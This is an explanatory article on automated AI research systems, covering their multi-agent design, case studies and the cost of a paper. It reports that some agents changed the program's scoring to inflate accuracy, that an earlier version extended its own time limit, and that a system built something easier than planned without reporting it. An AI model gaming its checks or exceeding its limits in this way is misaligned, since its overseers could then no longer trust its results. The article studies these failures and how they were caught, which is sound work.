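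Automatic drafting works for simple tasks, such as packing circles into a space, but Lange and colleagues report that it can fail on larger ones. They prepared the five tasks in their main evaluation by hand.

### One agent proposes and another tests

Several workers now explore the task in parallel. Each has its own workspace and its own best program so far, and repeats this cycle until the budget runs out:

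1. The worker imports the shared memory, which holds the other workers' conclusions.
2. An ideation agent reads the task, the earlier attempts and the worker's best program. It may not run or change anything. It writes a hypothesis that an experiment could prove wrong, a step-by-step plan, and a checklist (Lange and colleagues call it a rubric) of what a valid test must satisfy.
3. An execution agent writes new versions of the program, runs them and revises them within a fixed number of evaluations. It cannot overwrite earlier versions.
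4. The system compares each attempt with the checklist and records its score.
5. The worker shares what it has learned.

Writing the checklist first makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the results. It also lets the system detect when an agent has built something easier than planned without reporting it, as happened with the pest paper in 2025.

An attempt completes the planned test if it passes every item on the checklist. Regardless of the checklist, a program becomes the worker's new best if the evaluator accepts it as correct and its score is higher, so a program that fails its checklist can still become the basis for later work.

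Another weakness is that similar models write the checklist, run the experiment and judge whether it passed. *The Little Scientist* similarly criticises both earlier versions of The AI Scientist because their reviewer shared the biases of the models that wrote the papers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and suggest using judges from several model families.

### From the best program to an audited paper

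When the search ends, the system takes the best valid program from all the workers and studies why it works. One agent compares that program's code with the initial program and proposes baselines and ablations. Another rejects proposals that are irrelevant or impractical, or that change more than one thing at once. The system can repeat the runs with several random seeds. It also analyzes the finished program without retraining it, for example by reading its logs.

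These experiments would have helped the denoising paper, which credited its main gain to the wrong part of the method. But the experiments are only as informative as their baselines, and the system has no reliable way to turn published methods into working code for comparison.

A writing agent then drafts the paper and a map that links its claims to the evidence files. Ordinary programs check that the links work, that the paper compiles and that it fits the page limit. In every round of revision, a separate agent checks a read-only copy for numbers or conclusions that contradict the data. Both checks are meant to catch the kind of error that produced the "3.3% improvement" in 2024, but a claim can match its source file even when the experiment behind it is flawed.

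A companion tool, AutoIllustrate, draws explanatory diagrams that researchers can edit. It scored 37.5 on a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra compares generated diagrams with human-made ones and a score of 50 means equal quality. The best version of a rival tool scored 25.0.

### Seventy runs on five tasks

To see what matters most, Lange and colleagues paired various language models with four agent programs: Codex, Claude Code, Pi and OpenCode. They ran all 14 pairings on five tasks, for 70 runs. Each run had 20 research cycles and ended with a paper. The Automated Reviewer graded the papers. It again used o4-mini, with an example review restored to its prompt.

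Newer models tended to score higher, more clearly among Claude models than GPT models. The agent program mattered less. OpenCode ranked last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the model developers' own programs had no consistent advantage.

The 70 runs also allow a rough check on the reviewer, because each run has a measured result as well as a paper. Lange and colleagues ranked the runs within each task, once by the final program's performance and once by the paper's review score. The two rankings had a correlation of $r = 0.44$, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other ($r^2 = 0.19$). The relationship was positive on four of the five tasks and almost absent on the fifth, learned optimisation, in which a small network learns to train other networks.

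This is some evidence that review scores reflect more than polished writing. But the results appear in the paper, so the reviewer may just be scoring large numbers higher. Stronger models may also write both better programs and better prose, which would produce a correlation even if the reviewer ignored the results. The reviewer, o4-mini, is also much older and weaker than the best models whose papers it graded. Lange and colleagues treat its scores as a proxy for perceived quality, not as proof that the science is right.

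The top-rated paper on each task shows what the scores leave out:

| Task | Result in the top-rated paper | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimisation | Better results during development, mostly from more varied training | Near chance level on an unseen set of house-number photographs |
| World models, which predict the next frames of the game Pong | 49% less error than a reference model | One game, and one seed per setting |
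| Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features | 29% to 54% less reconstruction error | About 40 times slower to fit, and worse on a test of individual features |
| Predictions from tables of data | Accuracy averaged over categories rose from 0.606 to 0.778 | Ordinary accuracy fell from 0.781 to 0.766 |
| Hyperparameter optimisation | Clear gains when settings are of mixed types | No proven advantage over an older method on purely continuous settings |

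Claude Opus 5 wrote four of these papers, and DeepSeek Flash wrote the one on world models.

### Doc-to-LoRA: which fact did the question ask for?

The most instructive autonomous run started from Doc-to-LoRA, a method that Rujikorn Charakorn, Robert Lange and two colleagues published earlier in 2026. It lets a language model absorb a document once, so the text doesn't have to be in the prompt for every question.

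The method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a model's behaviour by adding a small correction to a large matrix of parameters:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$. Normally, a computer finds them by training. In Doc-to-LoRA, a second network, called a hypernetwork, reads the document and produces them directly. It splits a long document into $K$ chunks and makes a correction for each. The standard method then joins them all, which amounts to adding them:

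$$W' = W + \sum_{k=1}^{K} B_k A_k.$$

This can cause interference. Suppose one chunk gives a number for Anna and another gives a number for Boris. The sum contains both facts with equal weight, whichever person the question is about, so the model may answer with the wrong number.

The task measured this failure. Each text contained one to four named four-digit numbers, hidden in up to 65,536 tokens of other material, and the model had to retrieve one of them. The Agentic Scientist received the original paper and its code. It could change the architecture and the training, but not the underlying model (Google's small Gemma 2), the data or the test. Each version could train for up to three hours on one processor.

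In the run with Claude Opus 5, the system tried four approaches:

| Approach | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Redesign the part of the hypernetwork that produces the corrections | 32% |
| Add training objectives that reward keeping facts apart | 46% |
| Weight the chunks better, without looking at the question | 51.7% |
| Let the question decide which chunk dominates | 98.0% |

The 51.7% is a revealing number. Imagine a model that remembers every number in the text but not whose it is, and picks one at random. If texts with one, two, three and four facts are equally common, its accuracy is

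$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 52.1\%.$$

The best version that ignored the question did almost exactly as well, which supports the generated paper's explanation that the model had learned the facts but could not select the right one.

The solution compares the question with each chunk before merging. An existing part of the system turns every token into a list of numbers, so that the program can measure the similarity between two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their lists. For a question with tokens $q_1,\dots,q_m$, chunk $k$ gets the score

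$$s_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(q_i, c_{kj}),$$

where $c_{kj}$ is token $j$ in the chunk. Each word of the question looks for its best match, and the chunk with the best matches overall dominates the merge. This needs no new parameters and no extra training, and it raised accuracy to 90.8%. Building the correction from the most relevant passage within the chunk brought it to about 93%. Cutting chunks only between sentences, so that no fact was split in two, brought it to 98.0%.

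The Automated Reviewer gave the paper a 6 ("weak accept") and pointed out that most versions had been trained with a single seed, which matters because some runs collapsed to zero accuracy. The 98.0% also appears to be a score from the search, not from a separate final test. Even so, luck is very unlikely to explain a gap of 46 percentage points.

The method's usefulness outside this task is much less certain. Every hidden fact follows the same sentence pattern and the question repeats the name, so finding the right chunk is close to matching words. The system also cut the chunks at the boundaries used by the program that generated the texts, which real documents don't have. Merging also loses part of Doc-to-LoRA's appeal, because the system must now keep the chunks and search them for every question. An ordinary search tool could do that and paste the matching passage into the prompt, but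 the four approaches do not include this simple alternative. Lange and colleagues present the result as specific to this synthetic task and leave other kinds of text to future work.

A run with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex also came close to a perfect score, but one with DeepSeek V4 Pro in Pi stayed below 50%.

### An optimiser and a training recipe

Another autonomous run improved an evolution strategy, a method that tries many random variations of a solution and uses the best ones to guide the next round. The system started from a simplified form of CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy, and added some fixed rules and three tiny networks that adjust its steps. The task that guided the search was controlling a simulated four-legged robot. On that task, the new optimiser scored 1.191 on a scale where CMA-ES scores 1.

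The generated paper openly reports that the optimiser still scored 1.107 with the networks switched off, so the networks accounted for less than half of the improvement. They sped up early progress, but the optimiser ended with a better robot without them.

Lange and colleagues then tried the optimiser on seven other control tasks and report that it matched or beat CMA-ES on five. One of the five was a near tie, with the optimiser's average slightly lower (16.04 against 16.20). It did much worse on another task, a hopping robot, scoring 861 against 1,464. The optimiser is now part of evosax, an open-source library that Lange created.

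The third case was closer to pure hill climbing. The system improved a program that trains a language model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Over 50 cycles with Claude Opus 4.7, it tuned settings and combined several published techniques. The best program reached 68.0% accuracy on a test set the system had never seen, up from 47.8% for the initial program. This is a large practical gain, but Lange and colleagues say it came from known methods and note that one cannot tell from a score whether a gain came from this kind of engineering or from a new idea.

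They also used this task to test parts of their design. Two workers reached the level of a single worker in less than half the time, but four brought no further benefit. Sharing memory sped up progress but made no significant difference to the final scores. Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomy depends on the coordination between agents as well as on the model. These results support a weaker claim, that coordination saves time. Their comparison of different agents always includes the coordinating layer, so it cannot show how well a coding agent would have done alone.

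### Runs that changed their own scoring

In some of the training runs, the agents changed how the program was scored, which raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. The task was to find a better training method, but neither the task nor the checklist required the scoring to stay fixed. The evaluator accepted the programs. The researchers discovered the problem only when they audited the runs by hand, and they excluded the affected programs from their comparisons.

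Lange and colleagues compare this to the first version's habit of extending its own time limit. In both cases, the agent did something that no written rule prohibited. The developers could have prevented this change by keeping the scoring code out of the agents' reach, but checklists cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Agents can also follow instructions too strictly. On the same task, Codex kept so closely to the wording that it never tuned the settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its results.

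Lange and colleagues therefore want people to inspect even the results that pass every check. Their experiments were all in computational machine learning, and they say these do not show that the approach would work in a laboratory or in studies with human subjects. Only one paper made with the system has gone through outside peer review, and people contributed heavily to it.

### The Error Diffusion paper

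The artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted that paper, *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), as a talk. The researchers used a development version of The Agentic Scientist as a tool and take responsibility for the content. They disclose in the acknowledgements that AI generated ideas, ran experiments autonomously and refined hypotheses.

The paper is about how a network learns from its mistakes. The usual method, backpropagation, sends the error backwards through the same connections that produced the answer, and there is little evidence that brains can do this. Error Diffusion, which Isamu Kaneko proposed in 2000, broadcasts the error directly to every layer. It is also consistent with Dale's principle, the observation that a nerve cell generally either excites or inhibits the cells it connects to. Kaneko designed it for questions with two possible answers.

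Extending it to ten answers raises a problem, since each unit inside the network needs to know which of ten errors to respond to. The Agentic Scientist came up with a simple rule. With $C$ possible answers, unit $i$ listens to the error for answer

$$r(i) = i \bmod C.$$

With ten digits to recognise, unit 23 responds to the error for the digit 3. The system also found three adjustments that made training more stable. Together they raised accuracy from 50.4% to 96.7% on handwritten digits and from 11.6% to 61.7% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A rival method that does not follow Dale's principle did better on both, with 97.6% and 69.1%. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that 62% on CIFAR-10 is far from competitive with ordinary training.

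The ablations showed that the importance of two adjustments depended on the dataset, so testing on only one dataset would have been misleading. Removing the adjustment that widens the range in which a unit responds to errors lowered accuracy by 71.4 percentage points on the digits but only 15.1 on the photographs. Removing the one that balances the error signals between answers lowered it by 0.3 points on the digits and 47.9 on the photographs.

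This project also shows that the wording of a checklist can determine whether the system tests the intended method, even when accuracy changes little. Lange and colleagues compared three versions on the digits. With a loose checklist that did not forbid backpropagation, the system reached 96.9% accuracy but failed to implement Error Diffusion. With an explicit ban, it implemented the method correctly and reached 97.6%. A much stricter checklist led it to a narrower set of designs, and it reached 97.1%.

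People chose the research direction, the baseline, the benchmarks and the first checklist. They also decided to move the method to reinforcement learning and prepared the simulated environments for it. The system proposed and programmed the variants, ran the experiments and drafted the manuscript. Before submission, the researchers checked that the code matched the hypotheses and that the figures matched the code. They added statistical tests, removed citations that did not support the text and added missing ones, including Kaneko's original work, which survives only on an archived web page.

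| Stage | Words inserted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| From the system's draft to the submission | 664 (17.5%) | 405 (10.7%) |
| From the submission to the final version | 1,329 (32.8%) | 630 (15.6%) |

Word counts understate some of these changes. For example, the draft claimed that Error Diffusion "significantly exceeds" backpropagation in reinforcement learning. The researchers removed this major claim by changing the phrase to "performs on par with".

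The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. The first found the methods and results technically sound. The second liked the connection to neuroscience but thought the paper might suit a neural network conference better, and wanted clearer notation. The third was positive and asked for more intuition about how the method works. Lange and colleagues describe the later revisions as clarifications that did not change the evidence, although the revisions included new reinforcement learning results that obey Dale's principle.

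Some errors remained after all this checking. Yamada and colleagues give the method's score on Craftax, a survival game, as 20.9 in one place and 23.0 in another. The higher figure seems to belong to a variant that does not obey Dale's principle. They also write that the method's results vary more than backpropagation's in every environment, but their figures show less variation on two of the three simulated robots.

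## What a paper costs

Lu and colleagues put the cost of a paper at less than $15 in the abstract of their 2024 preprint, and at $10 to $15 later in the text and in the Nature supplement. They calculate this by dividing the cost of a run of about fifty ideas by the number of papers it produced.

Both publications list a rough total for every run, so anyone can redo the division. This table uses the Nature counts of papers that compiled:

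| Model (2024) | Cost of a run | Per paper, diffusion | Per paper, language | Per paper, grokking | Highest review score in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $250 | $6.76 | $13.16 | $10.00 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | $300 | $18.75 | $20.00 | $25.00 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Coder | $10 | $0.36 | $0.53 | $0.31 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $120 | $6.00 | $6.32 | $4.44 | 2 |

Only two of the twelve costs per paper fall between $10 and $15, both for Claude Sonnet 3.5. GPT-4o's were all at least $18, and DeepSeek Coder's were all under $1. The twelve runs cost about $2,040 in total and produced 269 papers, an average of $7.58 each. The per-paper figures are approximate, because the totals are round numbers and each model has the same total on all three templates. Claude wrote almost twice as many papers on diffusion as on language modelling, which should have made its diffusion total higher.

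### What the $15 pays for

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the $15 is based on the computing resources the system uses. Lu and colleagues say most of it goes to API fees, which model providers charge for the text their models read and write.

The DeepSeek runs suggest that the totals include almost nothing else. Each run used eight H100 processors for about 12 hours, or 96 processor-hours. If the $10 had also covered this processor time, each processor would have cost about ten cents an hour, far less than it costs to rent one. The totals also seem to leave out the Automated Reviewer. At the preprint's price of $0.25 to $0.50 per review, grading DeepSeek's 32 grokking papers would have cost $8 to $16, roughly the whole budget of that run.

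### Why failed ideas raise the price

A run pays for every idea it tries, including those that never become papers. The cost of a finished paper is therefore

$$\text{cost per paper} = \frac{\text{cost per idea}}{\text{share of ideas that become papers}}.$$

Running The AI Scientist with Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost just under $5 per idea on every template. Each paper cost about twice as much on language modelling as on diffusion, because only 37% of the language modelling ideas became papers, compared with 73% of the diffusion ideas.

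Runs with GPT-4o cost $5.84 per idea, about a fifth more than runs with Claude. Each finished paper cost more than twice as much as one from Claude, because GPT-4o finished only 28% of its ideas and Claude finished 53%. GPT-4o also tended to fail while writing the paper, after the run had incurred most of its cost, which wastes much more money than a crash in the first experiment.

DeepSeek Coder finished about as large a share of its ideas as Claude did, so its low price comes almost entirely from cheap tokens, which cost about 20 cents per idea.

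The independent test by Beel and colleagues fits the same formula. They paid OpenAI $42 for twelve ideas, seven of which became papers, so each idea cost $3.50 and each paper $6. That is less than a third of what Lu and colleagues paid per paper with GPT-4o, because each idea cost less to carry out and twice the share of ideas became papers. Beel and colleagues note that their experiments were simpler than Sakana AI's, and they consider $15 a realistic figure for a full paper.

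### Adding the processors

Rental prices for an H100 vary with the provider and the contract. The sums below use an illustrative price of $3 per processor-hour and scale in proportion to it.

At that price, the 96 processor-hours of a run cost $288, more than the API fees of any model except GPT-4o. With processor time included, a paper by Claude Sonnet 3.5 costs $14.54 on diffusion, $28.32 on language modelling and $21.52 on grokking. The cost of a DeepSeek paper rises from well under a dollar to between $9 and $16. An average Claude paper costs 24 times as much as a DeepSeek paper in API fees alone, but less than twice as much in total.

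These figures are probably too high for experiments this small. Lu and colleagues note that they underused the H100s and that cheaper processors would have taken a similar amount of time. For example, the denoising paper reports four experiments on four shapes each. At about 75 seconds per shape, the training takes 20 minutes, or $1 of processor time. Beel and colleagues needed no graphics processor because their recommender runs on an ordinary CPU. Their $6 excludes electricity and the university's computing cluster.

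### What the workshop paper cost

*AI Scientist-v2*, an online guide to the public code, lists these costs for the template-free version: a few dollars for generating ideas, $15 to $20 for a run of experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $5 for writing the paper with o1. SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI* lists the same range for the experiments, but both pages summarise the same code repository, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

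A single attempt therefore costs about $20 to $25 plus the ideas. That is the price of one try, and the team behind the workshop test made many. Applying the guide's prices to the numbers in the Nature supplement gives a rough bill for all three submissions:

| Item | Number | Assumed API cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of ideas | 2 | $5 | $10 |
| Experiment runs | 30 | $15 to $20 | $450 to $600 |
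| Drafts | 37 | $5 | $185 |
| All three submissions | | | $645 to $795 |

One of the three papers scored above the workshop's threshold, so $645 to $795 is also the API cost per acceptable paper, about thirty times the cost of a single attempt. Counting only the successful project's eight runs and 24 drafts gives $240 to $280, but that would be fair only if the team had known in advance which project would succeed.

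The estimate assumes that the workshop runs cost as much as runs of the public code and that every run and draft used its full budget. Runs that failed early would have cost less.

Computing costs are harder to estimate. Each run could include up to 57 experiments of at most one hour each. If every experiment had used one processor for the full hour, the 30 runs would have taken 1,710 processor-hours and cost $5,130 at the assumed rate. If the average experiment took six minutes, they would have cost $513. The six-minute average is more plausible for the successful paper, whose experiments trained a small network on 1,000 short sums.

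Human selection also saved money. People chose three of the 161 ideas, and each received ten runs and about twelve drafts on average. At the guide's prices, doing the same for all 161 would have cost about $34,000 to $42,000 in API fees. Some of the other ideas might also have led to acceptable papers, which would have lowered the cost per acceptable paper.

### Human hours

Human labour can cost more than the API fees. In Beel and colleagues' test, each paper took about 3.5 hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that comes to about $70 per paper, roughly twelve times what OpenAI charged.

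Part of that time per paper would shrink in a larger project. The student took 15 hours to write the template, which is more than two hours per paper across seven papers but 18 minutes across fifty. Each additional paper would still take time to read and check.

Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a similar paper alone, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. From this they calculate that the system is 3 to 11 times faster. The comparison assumes that the person produces equally poor work, which they say an experienced researcher would be reluctant to do. Correcting the invented numbers and adding the missing sections would take more time and reduce the advantage.

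The template-free version still needs people to sort its output. At least three members of the workshop team read papers to select the submissions and checked their code. Lu and colleagues don't report how many hours this took. If judging an idea took five minutes, a run half an hour and a draft 20 minutes, the 161 ideas, 30 runs and 37 drafts would have taken about 41 hours. At $50 an hour, the selection would have cost about $2,000, more than twice the API fees.

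Submitting a paper also takes up reviewers' time. If three reviewers spend two hours each on a manuscript, their time is worth $300 at the same hourly rate, many times the cost of generating a draft. A person who submits machine-written papers in bulk does not pay for that time, which is one reason the low price of generating them worries conference organisers.

### The successor's larger budgets

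The Agentic Scientist spends much more computing on each paper. Lange and colleagues set a limit for each research cycle, and every run in their main evaluation had 20 cycles. The limits therefore give a maximum for the search phase of one paper:

| Task | Limit per cycle | Maximum for 20 cycles | At $3 per processor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 2 H100s for 60 minutes | 40 processor-hours | $120 |
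| Learned optimisation | 2 H100s for 150 minutes | 100 processor-hours | $300 |
| Predictions from tables | 4 H100s for 150 minutes | 200 processor-hours | $600 |
| World models | 4 H100s for 180 minutes | 240 processor-hours | $720 |
| Hyperparameter optimisation | 8 CPU cores for 30 minutes | 80 core-hours | No H100s needed |

An average Claude paper from the template-based version used about 3.6 processor-hours. The paper on learned optimisation could use up to 28 times as much. The four H100 tasks had a combined limit of 8,120 processor-hours, or about $24,000, across all 14 pairings of models and agent programs. Actual use may have been lower, but the limits exclude the ablations, repeated seeds and other analyses run after the search.

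Lange and colleagues compared API costs on the task of training a language model to solve mathematics problems. Kimi K3, running in the agent program Pi, cost 75% less than Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. It reached similar scores faster and more consistently, and its programs did better on the final test set. They compared only the search phase, so the saving on a complete paper could be larger or smaller.

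The cheaper combination also needed more checking, because two of its three runs were among those in which the agent changed the scoring, for example by letting the model answer a question several times and taking a majority vote. Pi still reached high scores faster after the researchers excluded the affected programs, so the saving is probably real. However, the API bill does not include the cost of the manual audit.

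Automatic checks cost money too. Removing the steps that inspect each diagram roughly halved the running time of the diagram tool AutoIllustrate, but it also lowered the overall score from 37.5 to 31.8, mainly because the diagrams matched the described methods less faithfully. AutoIllustrate generally costs more per diagram than PaperBanana, which scores lower.

Lu and colleagues expect the price of AI to keep falling exponentially. That would make each request cheaper, but the price of a paper also depends on how many requests and experiments it takes, and each new version of the system has used more of both.

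### Drafts, acceptable papers and reliable findings

The cost of a draft is the best established of these prices. The template-based version usually costs $5 to $25 per draft in API fees, or less than a dollar with DeepSeek Coder. The template-free version costs about $20 to $25 per draft if the first attempt works.

An acceptable paper costs much more, though there is little evidence for how much. In the Nature results for the template-based version, only three of the twelve runs produced a paper that scored 4 or higher, the level that Lu and colleagues consider borderline for a workshop. Using GPT-4o cost about $900 in API fees and produced no such paper. The estimate of $645 to $795 for the template-free version is based on one success at one workshop. Lange and colleagues give no figure for The Agentic Scientist because they did not price the human work behind the Error Diffusion paper.

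Nobody knows what a reliable finding costs. The workshop paper passed review, but its test could not answer its research question, so the money spent on it produced no reliable finding about compositional generalization. Three of Beel and colleagues' papers had no wrong or invented numbers. Even if all three were sound, each would have cost $14 in fees and taken more than eight hours of work. A larger budget does not guarantee success, since both papers in Kapoor and colleagues' test scored badly despite $3,000 of computing credit each.

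A simple formula shows what the price depends on:

$$\text{cost per reliable finding} = \frac{a+g+wh}{q}.$$

Here $a$ is the API cost of a draft, $g$ is its computing cost, $h$ is the number of hours an expert needs to check it, $w$ is the expert's hourly wage, and $q$ is the share of drafts that pass the check. The published audits cover too few papers, many of them selected by hand, to estimate $q$.

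Suppose that a draft costs $9 in API fees and $11 in computing, that checking its code and data takes eight hours at $50 an hour, and that one draft in twenty proves reliable. Each reliable finding then costs $8,400. Eliminating the API fees would lower this by only about 2%, whereas halving the checking time would lower it to $4,400. Quick screening would also help, because experts could discard the weakest drafts before a full audit. Lange and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which autonomous runs explore many directions cheaply and people focus on the most promising ones.
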